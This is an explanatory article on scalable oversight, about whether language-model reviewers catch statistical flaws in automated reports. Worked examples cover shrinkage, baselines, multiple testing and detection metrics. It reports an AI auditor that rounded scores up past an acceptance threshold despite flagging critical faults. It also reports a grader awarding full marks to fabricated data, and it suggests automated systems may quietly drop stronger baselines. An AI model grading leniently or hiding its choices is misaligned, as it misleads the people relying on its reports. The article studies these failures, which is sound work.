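# Can language models catch flawed statistics in polished automated reports?

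## The question and how detection is measured

An automated report is a document with quantitative claims that an AI system produces largely by itself, by analysing a dataset and presenting the results in prose, tables and charts. Some are research papers, and others resemble the work of a consultancy or a statistics office, such as an evaluation of a tax policy or a review of hospital performance. They tend to be well written, but that is not evidence that their numbers are correct.

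Models can now produce such documents in minutes. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) gave seven language models an assignment based on one for third-year statistics students: find a dataset, analyse it and write a paper about it. Of 147 first attempts, 107 ran from start to finish. The quickest model took 7 minutes on average and the slowest took 36. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) describes a larger project at the University of Zurich, which generated 1,000 economics papers on policies around the world between January and April 2026. Some papers like these have passed peer review. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) mentions that in 2025 AI conferences and workshops accepted papers from "AI scientist" systems, which carry a project from hypothesis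 to manuscript with varying amounts of human help.

Public bodies also make decisions using reports that AI helped write. A $435,000 review by the consultancy Deloitte, published in November 2025, estimated that Wellington's city council in New Zealand had 330 surplus staff. According to RNZ's *Mayor says 'large chunks' of Wellington council Deloitte report written by AI* (2026), the review counted some employees twice, costed part-time workers at full-time salaries and overstated staffing expenses by $21.5 million. The mayor did not specify which chunks AI wrote, and Deloitte stood by its conclusions, so people may well have made the errors. Either way, the council received a finished, plausible report with a wrong headline number. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a Canadian case in which a provincial government's report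 on the shortage of nurses and doctors cited fake studies under the names of real researchers.

People cannot check all of this by hand. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025, according to *AI-Native Academia Should Build a Community Verification Layer* (2026), and it already draws on more than 20,000 reviewers. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott did not know how good their own 1,000 papers were, because skilled reviewers for all of them would have cost too much. Google has built a model-based reviewing agent for mathematics and computer science. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026), which introduces the agent, argues that human verification remains the ideal but takes too much labour to keep up with automated writing. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) observes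 that reviewing by language model had reached production scale by 2026.

An overseer is the person or model that checks a report before anyone relies on it. Using a model as the overseer is one form of scalable oversight, which covers methods of checking AI work that is too plentiful or too difficult for unaided people to check. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the problem of volume to Amodei and colleagues, who asked in 2016 how to make effective use of limited human oversight, and the problem of difficulty to Bowman and colleagues, who asked in 2022 how to supervise systems that may be better than people at the task itself. Much of the research addresses difficulty. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes the aim of this research as developing protocols, such as debate between models, that let a weaker system reliably supervise a stronger one.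 Bad statistics in routine reports are mostly a problem of volume. A competent statistician could probably find the flaws in any one report in an afternoon, but there are too many reports for statisticians to check them all.

So the question is whether a model in the overseer's seat notices what that statistician would. Four kinds of flaw make a good test, because each can sit inside a well-written sentence:

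- misused shrinkage, where shrinkage means pulling a noisy estimate towards a group average;
- wrong baselines, a baseline being the simple alternative or reference value against which a result is compared;
- selection effects, the distortions that arise when the choice of what to show depended on how it came out;
- invented confidence measures, numbers presented as certainty with no stated procedure or track record behind them.

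### An invented report

Suppose that a regional health authority asks an AI system to compare 40 clinics by readmission rate, the share of patients who end up back in hospital after treatment. The average across the clinics is 15%. The system returns a tidy document with charts, a methods paragraph and four main findings:

1. "After shrinkage, Clinic A's true rate is 18%."
2. "Our model predicts readmission with 84% accuracy."
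3. "Follow-up calls cut readmissions among patients over 70 (p = 0.03)."
4. "Overall confidence in these findings: 92%."

The p in the third finding is a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the calls had no effect. Researchers conventionally treat values under 0.05 as worth reporting. All four sentences are specific, and similar sentences appear in competent reports. None contains an impossible number, so an overseer who checked only whether totals add up would accept all four. A manager could act on any of them by sending inspectors to Clinic A, buying the prediction model or paying for more calls.

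If the authority forwards only the finished document, the overseer makes a document-only check, using the text, tables and figures without data, code or logs. Most checking of papers happens this way, but the missing material makes it much less accurate. When Luo and colleagues had a model judge whether automated research contained certain methodological faults, it was right 51% of the time from the paper alone, which is close to chance, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code.

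### Planted errors and answer keys

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott point out that handing verification to an overseer leaves open the question of how to assess the overseer. Experimenters usually do this with planted errors, which are flaws they insert on purpose so that they know the right answer. They then score the overseer's objections against an answer key, which lists the planted or confirmed errors.

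Scoring a review against the key requires judgement, since the reviewer may describe a planted flaw in different words. Experimenters often also use models for this. Zubeldia and colleagues had three models, each from a different company, vote on whether each review had found each planted error. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, used a model as judge and checked a few cases by hand.

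As Litvak acknowledges, planted errors may not resemble the errors that authors really make, and nobody knows how common each kind of error is in real papers. No scoring method fixes this, so a high score on planted errors shows that a model can catch flaws of the planted kind, but not how well it would catch flaws in an ordinary report.

### Recall, precision and false alarms

Recall is the share of real flaws that a checker finds. Precision is the share of its objections that are correct. The false alarm rate is the share of sound reports, or sound passages, that the checker flags.

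Studies report recall most often because planted errors make it easy to measure. Precision is harder to measure because people have to judge whether each objection is correct. To estimate recall in *To Err Is Human* (2025), the researchers put 90 mistakes into 15 papers and counted how many their checker found. For precision, they had to review 316 objections to 60 published papers one at a time and decide whether the checker or the original author was right.

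Recall alone can mislead, because a program that objects to every sentence has a recall of 100%. Real systems are more selective, but unless someone checks their objections, high recall may still partly reflect indiscriminate flagging. Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of them and made 512 comments. The same model without the extra reasoning caught 66 and made 704 comments, although systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments that matched no planted error were valid criticisms of the original papers.

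Even a checker with excellent recall and a modest false alarm rate can be wrong most of the times it flags a report. Suppose an overseer with 99% recall and a 10% false alarm rate checks 1,000 automated reports. That recall is plausible, since Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott measured 99% for one model in July 2026 on papers with a single planted error, up from about 30% eighteen months earlier. How often the overseer's flags are correct depends on the base rate, which is the proportion of the reports that are flawed.

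| | 200 of 1,000 flawed | 20 of 1,000 flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed reports caught | 198 | about 20 |
| Sound reports wrongly flagged | 80 of 800 | 98 of 980 |
| All flags | 278 | about 118 |
| Precision | 71% | 17% |
| Flawed reports passed | 2 | fewer than 1 |

The general formula is

precision = (recall × share flawed) ÷ (recall × share flawed + false alarm rate × share sound).

When flaws are rare, false alarms far outnumber correct flags. With 20 flawed reports, raising recall from 99% to 100% leaves precision at 17%. To bring precision back to 71%, the false alarm rate would have to drop from 10% to about 0.8%. Until it does, five out of six flags will be mistaken, and whoever follows them up will probably start dismissing them without checking.

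This overseer's passes are much more reliable than its flags. With 200 flawed reports in the set, it passes 722 reports, only 2 of them flawed. An authority could reasonably use it to decide which reports a person need not read, but would be foolish to reject reports based on its flags alone. This use depends on the 99% recall holding for natural flaws. If recall on those were 70%, 60 of the 780 reports it passed would be flawed, or one in thirteen.

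Authors also use "false alarm" and "false positive" for different quantities, and not all of them fit the formula. Zubeldia and colleagues report false-positive rates below 10% for most of the reviewers they tested, but they measure the share of objections to clean copies that were wrong. A reviewer that makes ten objections to every clean copy, nine of them fair, has a 10% rate on that measure even though it raises a false objection on every paper. *Can AI Review Improve Paper Drafting?* (2026), a study of 20 computer-architecture submissions, counts any AI comment that matches no concern of the human reviewers as a false alarm, even if the comment is right about something they missed. By that definition, the tool raised between 4 and 54 false alarms per paper, and it tended to raise more on papers where it recovered more of the human comments.

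### Four abilities under one name

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong, locate the flaw, judge how much it matters, and take it into account in the verdict. A model can do one of these and fail at the next, but studies of "error detection" often don't distinguish between them.

The distinction between noticing a flaw and locating it goes back at least to *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), which compared how well models could tell that an answer was poor with how well they could write a critique that showed a person the flaw. The models were better at the first, and the gap did not close as they grew larger. Those models are long out of date, but the distinction still matters when reading a detection rate, because an overseer that calls the clinic report "statistically weak" has noticed a problem without telling the health authority what to fix.

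An overseer can also object to the right sentence for the wrong reason. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tests for this, using citations of technical standards instead of statistics. Each faulty answer cited a standard that a newer one had replaced. Its matched control was the same answer to the same question, dated before the replacement existed and therefore correct. In a pilot, one open model flagged almost every old citation whatever the date, which would have looked like excellent detection without the controls. Shah and colleagues counted a catch only when the model named the cited document and objected that it had been replaced. Claude Opus 4.5 raised some objection to 19 of 48 correct answers that cited the current standard, but it never objected that the standard was out of date, so its false alarm rate is 40% if any objection counts and zero if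 only that one does.

The significance of a flaw needs to be measured separately from the correctness of an objection, because a list of correct objections can obscure the important one. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists rated comments on papers from the Nature family of journals separately for correctness, significance and evidence. A simple count of correct objections would score two of the models' comments equally. One was a correction that an expert accepted as factual and attributed to slight proofreading problems in the paper. The other, which an expert singled out and no other reviewer had raised, was that a comparison had defined its events inconsistently across periods.

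The last way to measure detection is by the grader's verdict. Alexander took one finished project, made seven copies with a different planted fault in each, and had seven models grade every copy three times. The untouched version averaged 95%. A copy with a false headline result averaged 92%, and one whose paper described an adjustment that the statistical model no longer contained averaged 90%. Only fabricated data lowered the average sharply, to 14%, because six graders gave zero, as the rubric required, while Claude Haiku 4.5 gave full marks. The marks alone don't show whether the graders missed the false headline result or noticed it and took off a point or two. The rubric probably also contributed to the high marks. It spread 108 points over 26 criteria, so a fault that ruins the main finding could lower the grade only slightly if it affected only a few of them.

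*The Last Human-Written Paper* (2026) comes closer to isolating the failure. In that study, a model auditing research packages flagged one kind of planted fault as critical in 22 of 23 cases, but did not lower the matching score to the level the scoring rules required. In 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded the overall score up just enough to clear the acceptance threshold. The proposed remedy is to have models produce only findings and to compute the verdict from them by a fixed rule, which requires someone to decide in advance which findings are fatal.

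## Misused shrinkage and wrong baselines, worked through

The first finding in the invented clinic report was that, after shrinkage, Clinic A's true readmission rate is 18%. Clinic A treated 20 patients and 6 of them came back, which is 30%. The step from 30% to 18% follows a standard formula and the arithmetic is right, though a reader new to statistics might suspect the AI system of making up the 18%. But the finding leaves out facts needed to judge whether 18% is a good estimate.

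### Why pulling estimates towards an average works

A rate based on 20 patients depends heavily on chance. Even if every clinic had a true rate of 15%, rates in batches of 20 patients would vary with a standard deviation of √(0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 20), or about 8 percentage points. Call this sampling error σ. Clinics' true rates also differ, so suppose they have a standard deviation of 4 points around the 15% average, and call that τ. In the usual model, described in *Shrink Responsibly* (Hull and Kolesár, 2026), true values follow a normal distribution around the group mean, and each raw value follows another normal distribution around its own true value.

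Now blend the two pieces of information:

estimate = B × group mean + (1 − B) × raw value.

The group mean misses a clinic's true rate by an amount with variance τ², and the raw value misses it by an amount with variance σ². The two misses are independent, so the blend has an expected squared error of B²τ² + (1 − B)²σ². Setting the derivative with respect to B to zero gives the value that makes this as small as possible:

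B = σ² ÷ (σ² + τ²).

For Clinic A, B is 64 ÷ (64 + 16) = 0.8, and the estimate is 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 30% = 18%. The expected squared error is 64 for the raw rate, 16 for the group mean and 12.8 for the blend. The square root of 12.8 is about 3.6 points, so a 95% range for Clinic A runs from roughly 11% to 25%. Calling 18% the "true rate" therefore overstates the result, even when everything else is correct.

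Analysts can't observe τ directly, so they usually estimate it by subtracting the variance due to sampling error from the variance of the raw rates, here 80 − 64 = 16. The formula shrinks estimates less when there is less noise. For example, Hull and Kolesár estimate how much elementary schools in Charlotte, North Carolina, raise test scores. Their raw estimates have a standard deviation of 0.121 and an average standard error of 0.052, so B is only about 0.18 for a typical school.

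Stein (1956), in *Inadmissibility of the Usual Estimator for the Mean*, went further than this derivation by proving that, with three or more unknown means, an estimator can beat the raw values on total expected squared error whatever the true means are. In 1961, James and Stein published a simple formula for such an estimator. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, showed that the formula arises naturally from the normal model when B has to be estimated from the data. They tried it on 18 baseball players, using each player's first 45 at-bats in the 1970 season to predict his batting average for the rest of the season. B was 0.79, almost the same as for Clinic A. Total squared error, on a transformed scale, fell from 17.56 to 5.01.

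The guarantee covers the total error, not the error for each player. Three of the 18 forecasts got worse, including the one for Clemente, whom Efron and Morris had included because he was an unusually good hitter. He began the season at .400, the formula lowered his forecast to .290, and he finished at .346.

### The average of whom?

Anyone who had followed Clemente's earlier seasons would have pulled his estimate towards a higher number. Similarly, if Clinic A is a specialist heart-failure clinic whose peers average 28%, its estimate should be pulled towards 28%. That gives 0.8 × 28% + 0.2 × 30%, or about 28%. B might be somewhat different among specialist clinics, but the estimate would still lie between 28% and 30%. A planner who trusted the 18% estimate would prepare for 18 returning patients in the next hundred, when about 28 would return.

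Medicare, the US public health insurer for older people, published hospitals' death rates after heart attacks on its Hospital Compare website, using a model that shrank every hospital's effect towards a single national average. Small hospitals had little data of their own, so they came out close to average. In *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting*, George, Ročková and colleagues (2015) examined whether this result came from the data or from the model's assumption, and concluded that it was a mistake. Earlier research had fairly consistently found higher death rates at hospitals that treat few heart attacks, even after adjusting for how ill their patients were.

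Each small hospital had too few patients to show that the model's forecast was wrong, but together they had enough. George and colleagues took the fifth of hospitals with the fewest heart-attack patients and checked the model against 1,302 people treated there in a later period, whose data had not been used to fit it. The model predicted that 23.1% would die within 30 days, and 28.3% did. When they let the shrinkage target depend on how many heart attacks a hospital treated, the prediction rose to 28.4%.

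An overseer can run the same check on the clinic report if it prints raw counts. The overseer pools the patients at all the specialist clinics, or all the small ones, and compares their actual readmission rate with the average of the clinics' shrunk rates. A large gap means the target is wrong for that group. Without the counts, the overseer has only hints, such as a methods paragraph that mentions "the overall mean" or a chart in which every small clinic sits near the middle. These hints are weak because the same chart would appear if the small clinics' true rates really were close to average. A single target is reasonable when a clinic's size and type have nothing to do with its true rate, and sometimes only someone who knows the clinics can tell whether they do.

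### Shrinking twice

Suppose the authority's data office had already shrunk the clinic rates before handing them over. The AI system mistakes the 18% for a raw rate and applies the formula again: 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 18% = 15.6%. Clinic A now looks ordinary, and each shrinkage step seems correct to anyone who checks it separately.

Animal breeders know this problem well, because they often work in two stages. A first model estimates each animal's genetic merit and shrinks the estimates, then a second model relates them to genetic markers and shrinks again. Ostersen, Christensen and colleagues (2011), in *Deregressed EBV as the response variable yield more reliable genomic predictions*, compared the usual procedure with one that undid the first shrinkage before the second stage. They measured reliability as the squared correlation between predicted and actual genetic merit. In 536 Danish pigs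 held out for testing, undoing the shrinkage made predictions 18 to 39% more reliable. For daily weight gain, reliability rose from about 0.25 to 0.34. Some of the improvement came from the correction also stopping the second model from counting information about parents twice. An earlier simulation of dairy cattle, which Ostersen and colleagues cite, found a slight loss from the same correction.

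The warning sign in a report is a multilevel model whose input column has a name like "adjusted rate" or "smoothed rate". The overseer should ask for the number of patients and readmissions behind one of the rates. If 6 readmissions among 20 patients (30%) appear in the input as 18%, the rate was already shrunk before it reached the model. The final rates alone can't show this, because 15.6% could equally be a single, correct adjustment of a different raw rate.

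Using the formula twice is fine when new data arrive in between. If Clinic A has another 20 patients next year and 6 of them return, as before, the old estimate of 18% becomes the target and its error variance of 12.8 replaces τ². B is then 64 ÷ (64 + 12.8), or 0.83, and the new estimate is 20%. Shrinking the pooled figure of 12 out of 40 once, towards the original 15%, also gives 20%. An overseer that objected to any second round of shrinkage would be wrong here.

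### Treating shrunk values as data

Suppose the report continues: "Adjusted rates have a standard deviation of just 1.8 points, so clinics in the region perform very similarly." If all 40 clinics are about the size of Clinic A, their raw rates have a standard deviation of about √80, or 8.9 points. Shrinkage multiplies each clinic's distance from the mean by 0.2, which reduces the standard deviation to 1.8. The true spread is τ, the 4 points already calculated by subtraction. Raw rates exaggerate the differences between clinics because they include noise, while shrunk rates understate them because the formula pulls each clinic's estimate toward the mean to guard against that noise. For this reason, Hull and Kolesár advise against shrinking when the aim is to measure the spread itself.

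A second misuse is to feed shrunk values into a new test as though they were exact. *Avoiding the misuse of BLUP in behavioural ecology* (Houslay and Wilson, 2017) gives an example with two personality traits in animals. BLUP is a common name for shrunk estimates from a multilevel model. Correlating the shrunk estimates of the two traits produced a p-value of 0.0019, which looks like strong evidence. A single model that kept all the original measurements, and with them their uncertainty, produced 0.12, which isn't statistically significant. Hadfield, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *The Misuse of BLUP in Ecology and Evolution*, had already shown this kind of error in published work. They reanalysed long-running data on Soay sheep and great tits with a test that allowed for the uncertainty, and the evolutionary trends reported earlier no longer had support.

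A phrase like "we then correlated the adjusted rates with staffing levels" should prompt the overseer to ask whether the second analysis accounted for the uncertainty in each rate. The methods section may settle this by describing one joint model. If it describes two separate steps, the p-value is suspect, but the overseer can't tell from the text how far off it is, and someone has to refit the model to the original data to find out.

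Economists disagree about whether putting shrunk estimates on the right-hand side of a regression corrects for noise. Many have held that it does, but Chen, Gu and Kwon (2025), in *Empirical Bayes shrinkage (mostly) does not correct the measurement error in regression*, show that this is true only under conditions that researchers rarely state. In a regression of staff turnover on raw readmission rates, noise flattens the slope to a fifth of its true size, because only 16 of the 80 units of variance are real. If every clinic has the same σ, shrinking the rates multiplies the slope by five and corrects it exactly. When clinics differ in size, the amount of shrinkage must also be unrelated to turnover once the true rate is taken into account. That condition may well fail, because small clinics may have higher turnover for reasons unrelated to readmissions. Chen and colleagues recommend dividing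 the covariance of turnover and raw rates by the raw variance minus the average σ², which doesn't require this condition. They reanalysed two published studies and found potentially important differences in one of them. An overseer should therefore object to using shrunk rates in a regression when clinic sizes vary widely, and accept it when they are nearly equal.

Shrunk values are meant for describing or choosing individual units, as Houslay and Wilson explicitly say. For example, *Cross-classified Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy (MAIHDA)* studied death rates after a first heart attack at 68 Swedish hospitals. The raw rates ranged from 3.45% to 17.32%, and the shrunk rates from 6.27% to 12.21%. Anyone choosing hospitals to investigate would do better with the shrunk rates.

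### Noise and confounding

Shrinkage corrects for luck but not for confounding, which is a difference between clinics that comes from something other than the care they give, such as older patients. Suppose Clinic A had treated 2,000 patients and readmitted 600. The sampling error would drop to 0.8 points, B would drop to about 0.04, and the estimate would be 29.4%. If the whole excess over 15% came from the patients' age, the formula would leave almost all of it in place, and more data would only make the misleading estimate more precise.

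In the Medicare data, 28.3% of patients died at the low-volume hospitals and 12.4% at the high-volume ones, a gap of 16 percentage points. The patients at the low-volume hospitals were older, 84 on average against 78, and nearly twice as likely to have dementia. When George and colleagues compared them with similar patients at high-volume hospitals, the gap narrowed to 8.5 points. They point out that unrecorded differences between the patients could explain some of the remaining gap.

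So a reader who sees a phrase such as "after shrinkage, Clinic A still performs worse" should ask which patient characteristics the analysis adjusted for. The text may make clear that it adjusted for none, but a reader can't tell from the text whether a list of adjustments was long enough. Even the data can't settle that unless people were assigned at random. Charlotte's school system assigned some places more or less at random, and Hull and Kolesár used those places to test their estimates and found no sign that the forecasts were biased. Most regions don't assign patients to clinics at random, so this test is usually unavailable for clinic comparisons.

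None of this matters if the authority only wants to know how many patients will return, for instance to plan beds. A rate not adjusted for the patients' age is the right one for that purpose.

### An accuracy that a constant beats

The second finding in the clinic report was "Our model predicts readmission with 84% accuracy." Since 15% of patients are readmitted, a rule that predicts "no readmission" for everybody is right 85% of the time, even though it identifies nobody who is at risk.

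An overseer that has both the 15% and the 84% needs only a subtraction to compare the model with the constant rule. But reports often give the two figures pages apart or leave out the first. The comparison also depends on what share of the test cases had the most common outcome, which may not be 85%. Developers sometimes test on a balanced set, in which half the patients were readmitted. On such a set, the constant rule scores 50%, and a model that scores 84% is doing well. If the report doesn't describe the test set, the overseer can't tell from the text which case applies.

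Losing to the constant rule doesn't prove that a model is useless either. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 patients are readmitted, and that the model flags 200 patients, including 95 of those 150. It raises 105 false alarms and misses 55 readmissions, which makes 160 errors and an accuracy of 84%. Yet a nurse who phones the 200 flagged patients reaches 63% of those who will come back. A reviewer can correctly object that 84% accuracy is no evidence in the model's favour, and that the report should instead give figures such as the share of readmissions caught and the number of false alarms.

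The same problem is harder to see when a model produces probabilities. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, counted as 1 for a readmission and 0 otherwise. Zero is perfect. Suppose that the report gives a Brier score of 0.130 and adds that a coin-flip forecast of 50% for everyone would score 0.25. That sounds like an error cut nearly in half. But a constant forecast of 15% scores

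0.15 × (1 − 0.15)² + 0.85 × (0 − 0.15)² = 0.1275.

Forecasters measure skill as 1 minus the model's score divided by the baseline's score. Against the coin flip, the model's skill is 1 − 0.130 ÷ 0.25, or 48%. Against the constant 15%, it is 1 − 0.130 ÷ 0.1275, or about −2%, so the model does slightly worse than giving every patient the same 15% risk.

A gap of 0.0025 might be due to chance in a small test set, and the overseer needs the individual forecasts to check. Negative skill can also be easy to fix. If a model ranks patients well but gives probabilities that are too extreme, rescaling them could make its skill positive. A coin-flip baseline is right if half the cases in the test set ended in readmission.

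### Beating a weak opponent

Constant rules are also a useful test of more respectable methods. Efron and Morris found that shrinkage cut total squared error by 71% compared with raw batting averages. Their published table has enough detail to try a cruder rule, which forecasts the group's average over the first 45 attempts for all 18 players. This rule's total squared error is about 5.66.

| | Clinics: expected squared error for each | Baseball: total squared error for 18 players |
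|---|---|---|
| Raw value | 64 | 17.56 |
| Group average for everyone | 16 | 5.66 |
| Shrunk estimate | 12.8 | 5.01 |

Shrinkage cuts the error by only 11% compared with this rule, and with 18 players a difference that small could be luck. Almost all of the large improvement came from not relying on each player's average over just 45 at-bats.

Efron and Morris's comparison with raw averages was still fair. Raw averages were the standard method in 1975, and statisticians doubted that replacing them was worth the trouble. John Tukey, for one, had estimated that the reduction in error would be no more than ten percent in practice. A paper arguing that people should stop using a method has to compare against that method. But it would be misleading to use the 71% to show how much information the formula captures about individual players.

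Whether a baseline is weak therefore depends on the claim. George and colleagues propose a good general standard, which is to compare a model with the advice people would follow without it. For heart attacks, that advice was to prefer a hospital that treats many of them, and Medicare's model did worse. For the clinic report, the baseline might be last year's readmission rates, or a short checklist of age and previous admissions. If the report says its model "outperforms existing approaches" but compares it only with an approach no clinic would use, the overseer should ask how the obvious alternative scores. The answer is rarely in the text. Efron and Morris printed every player's figures, so anyone can still test another baseline fifty years later, but most reports print only the totals. An automated system that picks its own baselines may also have tried stronger ones and dropped them, which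 only its logs would show.

### Starting from a bad year

A baseline can also be a date. Suppose that the region's readmission rate over five years was 15.1%, 14.8%, 17.0%, 15.2% and 14.9%. It would be accurate to say that readmissions have fallen 12% since year three, but they have fallen only 1% since year one. An unexplained starting point in the middle of the available data is reason enough to ask how the result changes if the comparison starts a year earlier or later. If the chart begins at the peak, the overseer has to ask for the earlier years.

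A baseline can mislead even when nobody picked its date dishonestly. Authorities tend to act on clinics that have just had a bad year, and a bad year is partly bad luck. Suppose a general clinic, with no specialism to explain its figures, readmitted 6 of 20 patients. The shrinkage formula gives an estimated true rate of 18%, which is also the best forecast for next year if its care doesn't change. An authority that sends inspectors to every such clinic can expect the average rate to fall from 30% to 18%, even if the inspectors achieve nothing. This is regression to the mean, and its size depends on the same B as in the shrinkage formula.

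Medicare's penalties for hospitals with too many readmissions provide a large real example of regression to the mean. The programme divided each hospital's readmissions by the number expected for similar patients at an average hospital, and fined hospitals whose ratio was above 1. Over the next three years the penalised hospitals improved, with their average ratio for heart failure falling from 1.086 to 1.038. Hospitals that had escaped a penalty got worse, which is hard to explain as an effect of the fines but is what regression to the mean would produce. Joshi, Nuckols and colleagues (2019) calculated in *Regression to the Mean in the Medicare Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* that regression to the mean explained between 74.3% and 86.5% of the penalised hospitals' improvement.

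Regression to the mean doesn't always explain so much. *Association Between Financial Incentives in Medicare's Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program* covers 2016 to 2019 and attributes 35% to 48% of the declines to it, depending on the condition. More than half of the improvement therefore has some other explanation, which may not be the penalties. Ziedan and Kaestner (2021), in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions?*, concluded that the methods in most earlier evaluations of the programme often could not support causal claims.

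An overseer reading "the ten worst clinics improved after inspection" should therefore ask how the authority chose the ten, and what happened to equally bad clinics that it did not inspect. If there were no such clinics, several years of data from before the inspections would help show how unusual the bad year was. A before-and-after comparison is more reliable when the starting date comes from outside the data, such as the day a law took effect everywhere, because the date was then not chosen in response to a run of bad luck.

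## Selection effects and invented confidence measures, worked through

The third finding in the clinic report was "Follow-up calls cut readmissions among patients over 70 (p = 0.03)." Suppose the AI system tested the calls in 20 subgroups, defined by age, sex, diagnosis and so on, and reported only the one with a p-value below 0.05. The calculation for the over-70s is right, but a p-value of 0.03 is much weaker evidence when it is the lowest of 20 than when it comes from the only test.

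### The best of twenty

If the calls do nothing, each test has a 5% chance of giving a p-value below 0.05. The chance that none of 20 independent tests gives such a value is 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the chance of at least one "significant" subgroup is 64%. The chance of at least one p-value as low as the report's 0.03 is 46%. Real subgroups overlap, since many patients over 70 also have heart failure, and this usually lowers these chances somewhat.

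The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05 ÷ 20 = 0.0025, and the p-value of 0.03 is far above it. The correction keeps the chance of even one false positive among the 20 tests at 5% or less, whether or not the subgroups overlap. An overseer needs only the p-value and the number of tests to apply it.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, argued that this is often too strict, because someone who announces ten findings may accept one mistake among them. They proposed limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of announced findings that are false. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in place i with a threshold of 0.05 × i ÷ m, where m is the number of tests. The largest p-value at or below its threshold counts as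 a finding, and so does every smaller one. Their example was a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 421 heart-attack patients, which reported 15 comparisons without any correction. Lower mortality had the fourth-smallest p-value, 0.0095. Bonferroni's threshold of 0.0033 keeps three of the findings and drops mortality. The new procedure keeps mortality as well, because the threshold for fourth place is 0.0133.

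For the clinic report, this procedure requires all 20 p-values. If 0.03 is the smallest, its threshold is again 0.0025, which it exceeds. It could still pass, but only if at least 12 of the 20 subgroups had similarly small p-values, because 0.05 × 12 ÷ 20 = 0.03. In that case the calls would seem to help most kinds of patient, and there would be no reason to single out the over-70s.

Some studies report enough for an overseer to check for selection effects. *Safe homecoming intervention after hospital discharge* evaluates a Swedish programme for patients aged 75 or older. After 90 days, 79.7% of the patients in the programme had avoided readmission, compared with 66.4% of the others (p = 0.006). The study also reports p-values of 0.079, 0.162 and 0.100 at 30, 180 and 365 days, and it calls the 90-day result exploratory because it tested several dates. The Bonferroni threshold for four tests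 is 0.0125, so the 90-day result remains significant after correcting for the choice of date. An overseer would be wrong to accuse this study of hiding its other tests.

Even without the other 18 subgroups, an overseer can test whether the calls' effect depends on age. A p-value of 0.03 means that the estimate is about 2.2 times its standard error, the typical size of its chance error. If the standard error is 2 percentage points, the calls appeared to cut readmissions among the over-70s by 4.3 points. If the cut among younger patients was 1 point, with the same standard error, the difference between the two is 3.3 points, with a standard error of √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 and a p-value of about 0.24. That is poor evidence that the calls work better for older patients, even though only one group's result is significant.

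### Why significant effects look too large

Now suppose that the calls do work, and truly cut readmissions among the over-70s by 2 points. With a standard error of 2 points, an estimate has to reach 1.96 × 2 = 3.9 points to be significant, so even the smallest significant reduction is almost twice the true one. For normally distributed estimates, the average reduction among those that reach significance is

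2 + 2 × φ(0.96) ÷ (1 − Φ(0.96)) = 2 + 2 × 0.252 ÷ 0.169 ≈ 5 points.

Here 0.96 is the distance in standard errors from the true effect to the threshold, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at that point, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of that point. A planner who read only significant results would expect the calls to prevent two and a half times as many readmissions as they do.

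*Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) calls this factor the exaggeration ratio. It depends on power, which is the chance that a study reaches significance when the effect is real. In the clinic example the power is only 17%. If the true effect were 2.8 standard errors instead of one, the power would be 80% and the ratio only 1.12. The exaggeration happens even with a single planned test instead of 20 subgroups, whenever people report the result only if it is significant.

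Gelman and Carlin's main example is a study of 2,972 people which found that the most attractive parents had daughters 56% of the time, against 48% for everyone else, with a p-value of 0.015. Earlier research on births suggested that any true difference would be well below one percentage point. They calculated that if the true difference were a full point, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have a 19% chance of being in the wrong direction.

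These calculations depend on a guess about the true effect, which has to come from outside the study. Lakens (2025), in *type s and m errors as rhetorical tool*, quotes Gelman as seeing their value as rhetorical, and notes that Gelman would not use the method in practice, although the 2014 article recommended it quite forcefully. An overseer can still use it to explain why 4.3 points is suspicious if other call programmes have achieved about 2, but needs shrinkage, and the estimates for all 20 subgroups, to replace the 4.3 with a better number. If the subgroups' average reduction is 1 point and their true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, B is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8, as it was for Clinic A, and the estimate for the over-70s falls from 4.3 points to 1.7.

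### One test chosen from many

Counting tests isn't always enough, because an analyst can run a single test and still have chosen it from many. *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) argues that most researchers with unreliable p-values look at the data and run one sensible analysis, but would have run a different, equally sensible one had the data looked different. They don't run many tests and keep the best. An AI system might print a table of readmissions by age, notice that the over-70s who got calls did well, and test only them. Had the under-50s done well, it would have tested those instead, perhaps explaining that younger people answer their phones. Because it ran only one test, a Bonferroni correction doesn't change the p-value of 0.03, yet the chance of a false positive could be nearly as high as with 20 tests.

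One published study the paper discusses links men's arm circumference to their views on redistributing wealth. In its American sample, the result wasn't significant when the researchers used the same questions as in Denmark, but it became significant when they dropped two questions that fitted poorly with the rest. They disclosed this and said that the two questions described European-style policies that might sound odd to Americans. Gelman and Loken accept that such decisions may make perfect sense, but they object that a p-value is valid only if the analyst would have made the same decisions whatever the data looked like.

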